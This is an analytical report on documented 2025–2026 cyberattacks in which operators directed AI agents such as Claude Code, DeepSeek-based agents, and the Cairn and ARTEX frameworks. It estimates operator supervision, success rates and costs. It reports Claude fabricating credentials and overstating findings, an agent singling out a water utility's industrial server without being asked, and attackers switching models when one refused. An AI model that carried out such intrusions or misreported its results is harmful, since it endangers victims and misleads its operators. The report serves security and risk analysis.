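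The companies that write these reports could benefit commercially from an alarming account. Anthropic makes the model that both attackers used and recommends the same model for defence. The security companies that analysed the Mexican breach sell protection. However, an AI developer also has a reason to play down how much its product helped a criminal.

Detected attacks are an unrepresentative sample too. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign because it went on for so long, and researchers could study the Mexican one closely because the attacker had left a server exposed. An operator who worked more slowly, or ran a freely downloadable model on private hardware, might never appear in a report. The reports also describe the break-ins and a few failures but rarely count failed runs, so readers cannot calculate how often the agent succeeded unaided or how often a person rescued a run.

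### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which would be 10% to 20% of the targets if a handful means three to six. This success rate is per target and reflects human help, and the group may have made many runs against each target. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, which may have cut some attempts short.

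A person started an attack by entering the name of a target. Software that the group had built then divided the attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, which worked with ordinary open-source security tools. The software also tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. People approved each escalation: the step from examining a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further machines, and the choice of which data to take and keep. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

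Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The first figure measures the agent's share of the work, not how often its attacks succeeded. The agent presumably did a similar share against many of the targets that the group never got into.

The estimate rests on limited evidence. Anthropic inferred it from the tempo of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, without defining a unit of work. The web summary first described thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected speed is too fast for someone typing each request, so it supports the claim that the agent worked largely by itself between approvals, but it doesn't show how much skill went into the instructions.

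The group's software probably took considerable skill to build. Someone had to know the order of an attack's phases, which tools each phase needs and where a person should check before continuing. The expert who wrote plans for Mamun and colleagues' test agents supplied similar knowledge. Because the group could reuse its software on every target, a few weeks of expert work might have improved every run without appearing as supervision of any of them.

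### How many agents one person could supervise

Anthropic gave two examples of how long the agent and the operator each worked. In the first, the agent surveyed a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it. An operator read the findings and approved the attack, and the agent then broke in and explored the target. The agent spent one to four hours on this and the operator two to ten minutes. In the second, the agent used stolen credentials to enter a database, extracted the contents and sorted them by value. The agent spent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

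If each agent-hour takes *a* minutes to review, one person can again review the work of at most 60/*a* agents. Anthropic did not say which review times went with which runs, so the table gives three possible pairings.

| Example | Short review of a short run | Long review of a long run | Long review of a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 30 agents | 24 agents | 6 agents |
| Extracting data | 24 agents | 18 agents | 6 agents |

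Longer runs probably need longer reviews, in which case one person could supervise 18 to 30 agents. Pairing the shortest review with the longest run would raise the number to 120 for breaking in and 72 for extracting data, but the operator would then be approving four hours of an agent's work after two minutes of reading, or six hours after five minutes.

All these figures are upper bounds, partly because people take breaks and runs finish at awkward times. The figures also leave out the time spent choosing targets, building and repairing the software, and checking claims that turned out to be false. Both examples describe attacks that worked, and a run that gets stuck probably needs more attention than one that ends with a tidy summary. An operator supervising two dozen agents would also catch fewer of each agent's errors.

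Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10–20% of the effort in the campaign as a whole. If effort means working time, each agent-hour took 7 to 15 minutes of human time, and one person could support only four to nine agents. The first two pairings in the timed examples imply a much higher number, because people supplied only 3–5% of the combined working time in them. However, "effort" may not mean time, and some of the human work may have been preparation that would not grow with the number of targets.

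Approving the whole campaign would still not have taken long. If Anthropic's figure of four to six decisions applies to each target, 30 targets would need at most 180 decisions. At two to twenty minutes each, these would take one person no more than 60 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. The real total was probably smaller, because many attacks would have ended before the later decisions.

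### Credentials that did not work

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to validate every result carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It did not say how many claims were false, so readers cannot calculate what share of the findings were real.

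This was a bigger obstacle for some claims than for others. An operator or a script can test a password in seconds without any expertise, although each failed login gives the defender another chance to notice. Exploits were also easy to check, because the group's system waited for the attacked machine to send back a signal. Checking whether a document is secret or valuable is harder. An operator would have to search for it elsewhere or know the target's business, and an intelligence service has analysts for that purpose.

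The review times do not seem to include this checking. Ten minutes is enough to read a summary and approve the next step, but not to re-examine four hours of work. Either the group validated results at another time, or software did most of the checking, or the operators often approved steps based on claims they had not checked. Any of these would fit Anthropic's account. Both the third possibility and good defences would help to explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

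The agent's own checks were evidently not enough, since Claude tested stolen credentials as part of its normal work and still reported that some worked when they did not. A false success is worse for the operator than an admitted failure, because the next phase then relies on access the operator does not have.

### Approval is not correction

When an agent needs an operator's permission to continue, the approval step can improve reliability only if the operator refuses bad steps more often than good ones. Refusing a bad step doesn't by itself fix it, and an operator who approves everything adds no reliability.

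The timing of an approval also limits what it can achieve. In Anthropic's first example, the operator reviewed the exploit before the agent used it on the target, so an expert could have stopped a clumsy attempt that would have alerted the defender. In the second example, the operator reviewed the work after the agent had entered the database and downloaded its contents. The operator could still discard worthless data, but could no longer prevent mistakes in those steps that would have exposed the intruders.

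Anthropic described in detail how operators approved the agent's work but said almost nothing about how they corrected it. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said the operators approved or redirected the agent at a few points, mostly with simple commands. Redirecting might mean correcting an error or only choosing another target. If an operator told the agent only that something looked wrong, this feedback was similar to the bare failure message in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, which left most failures unrepaired.

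The operators may have corrected the agent's work more than Anthropic described. The company published no transcripts, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. If an operator took over a failing attack by hand, or asked a different company's model for help, Anthropic's records would not show it. The evidence is therefore stronger that people spent little time directing Claude than that they needed little skill.

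Anthropic and outside specialists both told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out such attacks. The campaign doesn't test that prediction, because a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group ran it.

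### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security specialists distrusted the report from the start. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could use to recognise the same attacker. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry rejected the attribution as an accusation without evidence, according to The Debrief.

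Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because without such traces no outsider can check the number of victims or the agent's share of the work. The Debrief suggested that detailed logs and victims' names could have helped imitators and complicated law enforcement. That would justify withholding some details, but security companies routinely publish technical indicators. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, so a few people outside the company may be able to judge the claims.

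In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users don't get such results. But the 80–90% in Anthropic's report is the agent's share of the work, which it could have reached despite many failures and refusals. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude invented results, which fits Tentler's experience better than he allowed.

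The Mexican breach is better evidence against the sceptics because companies other than Anthropic recovered the attacker's own files. It shows an agent doing much of the technical work in real intrusions, though it can't confirm the details of GTG-1002.

### Nine government bodies in seven weeks

Gambit Security's April 2026 technical report describes attacks on nine Mexican government organisations between late December and mid-February. The Israeli security company had recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in February. The attacker used Claude Code for most of the hands-on work and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to process stolen data. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records.

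Accounts differ on the number of victims. Gambit first counted ten agencies and a financial institution, according to *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026). In *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos, an industrial security company that helped with the investigation, counted 11 government organisations and a water utility. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

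Other evidence suggests that the campaign Gambit described was probably real. The security company TrendAI found a server the attacker had left unprotected and read the conversations between the operator and the agent. TrendAI's *Vibe Hacking* reports that, according to these conversations, the attacker compromised six Mexican government entities between 27 December and 4 January. It also matches the technical traces to those in Gambit's report. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (2026). The extent of the theft is less certain than the intrusions themselves.

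Gambit counted 1,088 operator prompts, which led to 5,317 agent commands over 34 sessions, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. On average, the agent ran about five commands per prompt, and each session had 32 prompts and about 156 commands.

This operator appears to have supervised the agent much more closely than GTG-1002 did. Even if every session lasted eight hours, the operator would have written four prompts an hour, whereas Anthropic's examples had one review every one to six hours. Yet the agent did a similar share of the work in both campaigns. Live Science reported that Gambit attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude, compared with Anthropic's 80–90%. The two companies measured different things, but an agent can evidently do most of the work whether a person checks its work every few hours or every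 few minutes.

The average of five commands per prompt doesn't measure how often the agent failed, because many prompts must have set new tasks or asked for the next step, and others dealt with requests that Claude had refused. The total of 1,088 prompts is only an upper limit on the number of corrections the operator typed. The average can also hide large differences between prompts, since one might start a scan of hundreds of machines and another might change a single line of code.

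The operator did not need to read most of the stolen material first. Live Science reported that the operator had GPT-4.1 analyse data from 305 internal servers, then gave the resulting 2,597 reports to Claude. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told VentureBeat that Claude produced thousands of reports with plans for the human operator, including which internal systems to attack next. The models therefore provided some of the direction, but the operator still decided whether to go ahead.

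### One person or several, and how skilled

VPNCentral noted that Gambit blamed a small group in March and a single attacker in April. Live Science still described a small group after the technical report appeared, and TrendAI, which read the conversations independently, did not say whether the Spanish-speaking operator was an individual or a group. A single operator is somewhat more likely because Gambit's April report is more detailed than its March account, but no published evidence settles the question.

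Whether the operator was one person or a group affects how much human labour and knowledge the campaign took. One person writing 1,088 prompts over about seven weeks would average 22 a day, which is easily manageable. Members of a group could have had different skills, and some could have been attacking by hand while another wrote prompts. The prompt count would then leave out much of the human work.

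The unidentified attacker could hack without AI. They breached several of the victim organisations manually, according to Gambit's findings in Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) likewise described an attacker who combined manual techniques with AI. The campaign is therefore poor evidence about novices. An AI developer could also miss part of such a campaign, because an intrusion done by hand would leave no trace in Anthropic's records.

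The operator was probably a competent intruder who could judge much of the agent's work on ordinary office networks but had little to contribute beyond them. Investigators found no sign of experience with industrial systems. The operator also left a server full of conversations open to outsiders, which is a basic mistake for someone who wants to stay hidden.

### What the operator did when the agent failed

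GTG-1002's operators approved steps, but the Mexican operator also corrected the agent. TrendAI found that this operator used the agent mainly as an assistant, supervised it, and interrupted and corrected it whenever it went in the wrong direction. This is the clearest evidence in either campaign of a person correcting an agent's work during a real attack. TrendAI did not count the interruptions or report how many runs they saved, and "the wrong direction" may sometimes have meant only a direction the operator didn't want.

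The operator also had the agent keep written notes on each victim so that a later session could pick up unfinished tasks. GTG-1002's agents kept similar records, which let one operator take over from another. Good notes let an attacker restart from the last recorded step, but they also preserve any false finding that nobody has removed, so somebody still has to check them.

VentureBeat reported that the attackers also consulted a different model, asking ChatGPT how to move further into a network when Claude got stuck. In some of these cases, Claude may have refused to help rather than failed technically. Switching models added little in Shi and Assunção's calculations, but an intruder who can tell which model's advice is sound might gain more. The practice seems to have continued, since Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a related campaign in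 September 2026 whose operators used their own chat interface for troubleshooting.

Failures also led to better tools. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside compromised networks and kept revising it in response to what had failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Running the tools on the network provided much of the verification, because a tool that fails usually produces an error or no result. The operator mostly had to tell Claude the outcome, which takes less knowledge than explaining it.

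TrendAI saw some attacks fail despite the operator's involvement because the agent could not find a way to move from the first compromised machine to others. It attributed this to the victims' strong security, and an expert's correction can't help if no route exists. But the logs would look the same if a route existed and neither the agent nor the operator found it, so the failures may partly reflect the limits of both.

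TrendAI also described a second campaign, in which a Portuguese-speaking attacker used an agent against financial organisations in Brazil from April 2026, with similar methods. The researchers had only the attacker's scripts and programs. Without the conversations between the attacker and the agent, they could tell that an agent had written some of them, but not which model it was or how closely anyone had supervised it.

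### The failed attempt on a water utility

In January 2026, the attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Companies usually keep their office networks separate from operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes such as pumping. An intruder who crossed from one to the other could cause physical harm.

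The operator had asked Claude only for a broad survey of the office network. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the agent identified a server connected to the industrial systems without being asked and recommended it as a priority target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. Both rounds failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control systems.

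Claude supplied knowledge that the operator lacked. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI, and saw no sign that the attacker had a meaningful understanding of industrial control. Claude recognised the server's importance within hours of gaining access to the office network, which would normally take an intruder much longer. Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of such systems. The case supports his claim only for finding a target, because the attacker never got through the first login.

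When the passwords failed, the agent had no working alternative and the operator lacked the industrial expertise to suggest one. The second round only repeated the general approach of the first. Because nobody with that expertise tried, Dragos's evidence can't show whether a specialist would have known another route or recognised sooner that there wasn't one.

The failure also does not show how far a more determined attacker would have got. This attacker had no prior interest in industrial systems and could steal data from other victims instead, much as the operator in the firewall campaign skipped difficult targets. Someone who wanted to disrupt the water supply would have had reason to keep trying or to find a specialist. Even after logging in, an intruder would have had to understand the equipment to cause damage. Dragos, which has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously,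 said it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure in this way.

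## Attack reports in which the operator could not or did not correct the agent

The attacker in Mexico interrupted the agent when it went wrong. Other attackers in 2026 lacked the skill to do that, or had it but did not intervene. Many still broke into organisations because they had so many targets that they could fail at most of them and still succeed at some.

### Six hundred firewalls

A firewall controls which traffic may enter a network, so an intruder who takes one over can often reach the computers behind it. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS's researchers think the attacker, who used at least two commercial AI services, was one person or a small group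 seeking money.

The attacker needed no software flaw to get in. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second check. A login either works or fails, so software could do the verification. An attacker who tries N targets and succeeds at a share s of them can expect

N × s

successes, and a list ten times as long makes up for a success rate ten times lower. AWS did not publish the number of firewalls tried. If one in a hundred had let the attacker in, 600 successes would have taken 60,000 attempts, which a script can make with nobody watching.

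Correcting the AI would have meant continuing to work on targets that resisted, but this attacker skipped them. The AI services produced plans with technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. According to AWS, they could not debug a failed attempt or find another way in. Once, when stuck inside a victim's network, they gave an AI service a full description of it and asked for a new plan, which they could do without understanding why the old one had failed.

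The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations and targeted their backup servers, a common preparation for ransomware, but largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The figure of 600 overstates the number of victims, because some of the devices belonged to the same organisation.

### How AWS judged the attacker's skill

AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. Its evidence comes from files the attacker left on a publicly accessible server, including AI-written attack plans, tool source code and the attacker's working notes. The code looked like unrefined AI output. For example, its comments only restated function names, and it broke in unusual conditions. The notes recorded repeated failures.

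Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The attacker left the code unrefined but may have been able to improve it. Leaving a server open is careless, but the competent attacker in Mexico did the same. Many of the recorded obstacles arose because the target had already fixed the flaw or ran a version that never had it, so an expert using those attacks would have failed too. The pattern over five weeks is stronger evidence, since a skilled intruder with passwords to so many networks would probably have got further into some of the harder ones.

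AWS also believes that a campaign of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. It has no comparison to test this judgement of how much AI helped, and attackers were guessing passwords in bulk long before AI. AI probably helped more after the first login, by writing the tools that sorted the stolen data and explored the networks.

### An agent left alone and an operator working by hand

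Another attacker left an agent to work on its own despite being technically skilled. In July 2026 Unit 42 described this Chinese-speaking attacker, who claims to be a security researcher and maintains an automated service that collects news of exploitable flaws. The attacker sent tasks by chat message to an agent running on a DeepSeek model and attacked other targets by hand. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the attacker had given the models.

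Unit 42 recovered one attack session, from 7 May, and found no human input in it after the initial task. The agent picked a flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but the settings on the one it identified as vulnerable blocked the attack. It then surveyed other products and switched to a workflow program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them, managed to check about 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but all three required a login that the attack could not get past. The recovered record ends without a successful break-in.

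An expert correcting the agent could not have changed the settings on those machines, but a longer list of targets might have helped. If 1% of the 25,209 installations had been open to attack, there would have been about 250 potential victims, and a sample of 100 would still have had a 37% chance of missing them all. Unit 42 thinks the agent was narrowing its search to save computing. The narrower search lost the advantage of trying many targets, which had worked for the firewall attacker.

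The same person manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. They attacked a Malaysian government body over several days, refining the method as they went. The manual attacks used different flaws against different targets, so they don't show that the person was a better attacker than the agent. The person may also have used AI in the manual work. They had given OpenAI's coding agent Codex full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and no record of those conversations survives on the server.

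The agent made its most damaging mistake when the attacker asked it to start a file server. It shared the whole home directory, including target lists, access keys and the agent's own session logs, which is how Unit 42 discovered the operation. The attacker had been careful elsewhere and would probably have stopped this command if they had looked at it first.

### Google's reports during 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group regularly surveys how attackers use AI. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported productivity gains in tasks such as writing malware. In May, the group described criminals who had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it against many victims. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

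Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in September Google had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" in real attacks. But the same survey included an attacker who had taken over a company's cloud systems and used agents there to steal passwords from other organisations. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it yielded thousands of credentials. The agents ran the scanning and fixed problems by themselves. Google evidently did not count this as fully autonomous, perhaps because a person had set it up from a chatbot.

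In early November the Google analyst Rohit Nambiar saw no evidence of hacking without a human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. On 16 November Google reported its first case of attackers automatically finding and exploiting flaws with no person involved. The system, called exploit_agent, works out which flaw a new patch has fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it.

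Those are only two stages of an attack, and it is unclear how well the system performs them. The server that hosted it held data stolen from victims, but Help Net Security reports that the server also held ordinary password-guessing tools, so the data could have come from the system or from those tools. A note in the configuration called the system a pilot. Its operator, who wrote comments in Russian, connected several AI models into one working system, which takes some programming skill or an AI model that supplies it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, so Google does not seem to regard exploit_agent as one.

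### Two groups of Cairn users

Cairn is a free software framework that organises AI agents around a goal and keeps them working on it. Its author says it was not designed for attacks. From about 2 October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found some two dozen Cairn installations that attackers had left open to view. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes the busiest user. That person's agents tried more than 1,200 shopping and company websites and broke into over 100. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the kinds of attack to use. Fagerland says the agents did the rest without supervision, from searching for a weakness to breaking in.

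A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* gives the same average for all sites, which would total about 27,600 hours of work in less than a month. At that rate, at least 38 sites must have been under attack at once on average, and someone supervising them around the clock could have given each less than two minutes an hour.

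Fagerland estimated that the models cost the attacker about $5,000, or $50 per break-in and roughly $4 per site tried. At these prices, correction is hardly worth anyone's time. Let c be the cost of an attempt, and suppose a person could multiply the success rate by r by spending working time worth h on each site. Correction lowers the cost per break-in only if

h < (r − 1)c

Doubling the success rate would justify spending at most $4 per site on a person's time. The agents got into about one site in twelve, so even raising the rate to 100% would justify at most $46 per site, which buys less than half an hour from an expert who charges $100 an hour. This assumes that the attacker has more sites to try and values every break-in equally, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs one particular site.

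The count of 100 comes from the attacker's Cairn records, which Reuters reviewed independently. Agents can record successes that never happened, as Claude did for GTG-1002, and there is no sign that anyone checked these records. Some break-ins were certainly real. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had hit a separate site that carried only product support information, and two smaller businesses acknowledged being compromised. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

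Even so, the agents could change their approach when one failed. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and reported getting in after hours of trial and error. They were doing some of the correcting that a skilled operator used to do. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed.

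Another Cairn user chose targets more deliberately. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Unit 42 traced 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and civil-society groups. The attackers gained access or took data at ten of them, often after entering little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran all the operations, probably to collect intelligence for China.

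This operator didn't correct the agents' steps, as far as the findings show, but did help in other ways. For one semiconductor supplier, the agents started with network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had collected beforehand. The operator had also added a package of attack skills that the public version of Cairn lacks. When a cheap DeepSeek model failed against a target, the operator apparently tried again with a stronger one. Switching models only requires noticing a failure, but customising the framework suggests technical competence.

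### CyberStrikeAI before and after the break-in

Reports on another free framework, CyberStrikeAI, show agents taking over from people at different points. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an attack on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The security company Kaspersky found that people broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they installed the agent's link to the network, it took three to four days to compromise the accounts that control the whole network. Exporting a database and stealing passwords from several machines took less than an hour.

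Kaspersky has strong evidence that the agent succeeded, but the agent started inside the network, as agents do in AISI's tests. The people who gave it that access could evidently carry out an intrusion themselves. They also set the goals, while the model chose the commands.

TrendAI studied a user who used 44 agents to automate every stage of the attacks, from finding weaknesses to stealing data and writing reports. In a short period in October, the agents checked at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. TrendAI confirmed serious compromises at only some of these and found no evidence of a successful break-in at many, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). NDTV noted that the report on every target had the same format. The shared format indicates an automated process but is weak evidence of the operator's skill, because the framework can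 produce a tidy report for anyone.

### ARTEX and the FBI's alert

ARTEX, a free framework that appeared in July 2026, spread fastest. The FBI warned on 13 November that it lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four campaigns.

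| Campaign | Operator | Attempted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| South Korean banks | One Chinese-speaking attacker | Several banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean organisations | A gang; police arrested seven suspects | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
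| Governments and companies in 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations | At least nine compromised |

The FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to attempted logins, although some news accounts described the 2,250 ConnectWise customers as victims. The security company Huntress identified 162 compromised customers, about 7% of the 2,250.

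Vapor Panda's success rate depends on what counts as a success. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, or under 5% of the targets. It also told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence of a compromise. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents that were probably using ARTEX, but Amazon similarly could not verify the successes the agents claimed elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

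CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator stepped in at decision points to give Vapor Panda's agents written instructions. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 export of the body's mail directory and another key from a leaked email. The agent was unlikely to have found these keys by retrying, and it used them to read mailboxes and reach the internal network.

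Accounts of the group's skill conflict. Nambiar called its campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda as already sophisticated. CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021 and read its instructions to the agents, so its judgement deserves more weight. The bank attacker fits the FBI's description better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes one person, apparently after money, who carried out several intrusions within a short time and typed their own username and location into a prompt. Revealing those details was careless, but it doesn't prove that the attacker lacked technical skill.

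### Unnecessary operators or cheap failures

These cases may suggest that operators are becoming unnecessary for easy targets. The strongest support comes from the two Cairn campaigns, in which short instructions led to many break-ins and the agents got round some obstacles on their own. These campaigns show that an attacker can succeed with little human attention, but the evidence that an attacker can succeed without expertise is weaker. The firewall attacker is the only one whose skill investigators examined closely and found low, and several of the others had customised their software or belonged to established groups.

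Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk from low-risk attackers. But organising many agents is also a skill, although free frameworks may supply much of it. Much of the evidence on Cairn and exploit_agent came from exposed servers, so careless operators are probably overrepresented.

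The other reading is that these systems succeed only where failed attempts cost little. The Cairn user paid $4 per site, and an attacker can spend even less when someone else pays. Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to run AI services that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). In other incidents that Google's responders handled, attackers ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's account. An attacker with stolen access has no financial reason to correct an agent instead of restarting it.

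Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion tokens of input in a single intrusion. Google reports that underground resellers charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, so that input would cost between $140 and $35,000. The group may have paid much less by running models on its own machines. But if a typical attempt cost even $140, doubling the success rate would justify more than an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour. This difference in costs could explain why the group's operators stepped in while the user who attacked shopping sites did not.

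Failed attempts can also get an attacker detected. Google observed that attackers using these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces that defenders can recognise. A noisy agent should do badly against a single well-monitored target under the earlier formula for success before discovery, but that formula applies only if discovery stops the attacker. An alarm changes little if an intrusion takes three hours and the defender needs a day to respond. The FBI likewise warned that ARTEX's noise may trigger alerts while its speed leaves little time to act on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

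Unit 42's Cairn case is the hardest to explain solely by the fact that failed attempts do attackers little harm. The attackers targeted specific organisations and got something from ten of nineteen. But they used familiar weaknesses, such as weak passwords and old flaws. One of the successes was an open registration page tied to a defence-policy programme. A large organisation has many systems, so an attacker who will accept any of them has many targets within one victim. The FBI reported that ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. Having many targets can therefore make up for an unreliable agent even when the attacker has chosen the organisation, unless the attacker needs a particular system within it.

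Agents have also helped attackers get deep into a single organisation. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports on an intrusion that Unit 42 estimated would normally take people about two weeks. The attack used more than 50 known techniques. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading AI models, and Unit 42 found signs of several agents working in parallel. Those signs do not show how often a person stepped in, so the case is better evidence of speed than of an agent succeeding without correction.

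## How developers and experts count human help in risk assessments

AI companies assess their models for dangerous abilities before release, when nobody knows who will use them, so they have to assume an operator. The result depends heavily on which operator they assume. In the optimistic version of the earlier twenty-step example, a single run succeeds 12% of the time for a novice who can't judge the agent's work and 80% of the time for an expert who catches nine errors in ten. A team with such an expert and the money for a second run would succeed 96% of the time.

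The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to specify the attacker in each threat scenario and the bottleneck that AI help would remove.

### The operator each threshold assumes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. Models at the High level need strong safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still applied the Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra in September.

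Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes CB-1 and CB-2, the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 is the version for vetted partners, with some of those safeguards removed.

| Threshold | Assumed operator | What the AI must be able to do |
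|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningfully help create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating them |
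| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who sets only a broad goal | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the scarce expertise needed for a novel weapon |
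| Anthropic, cyber, Tier 1 | Someone who supplies necessary input | Give meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack |
| Anthropic, cyber, Tier 2 | Nobody | Conduct whole operations alone, developing new capabilities and adapting to stay in a network |

The chemical and biological thresholds mostly concern help to a person, while the upper cyber thresholds require the system to act alone, plausibly because an agent can do nearly all of a cyberattack through a computer but laboratory work needs hands or special equipment. A "novice" in OpenAI's framework knows more than the word suggests, so some participants in the biology trials, who had no scientific training, would not qualify.

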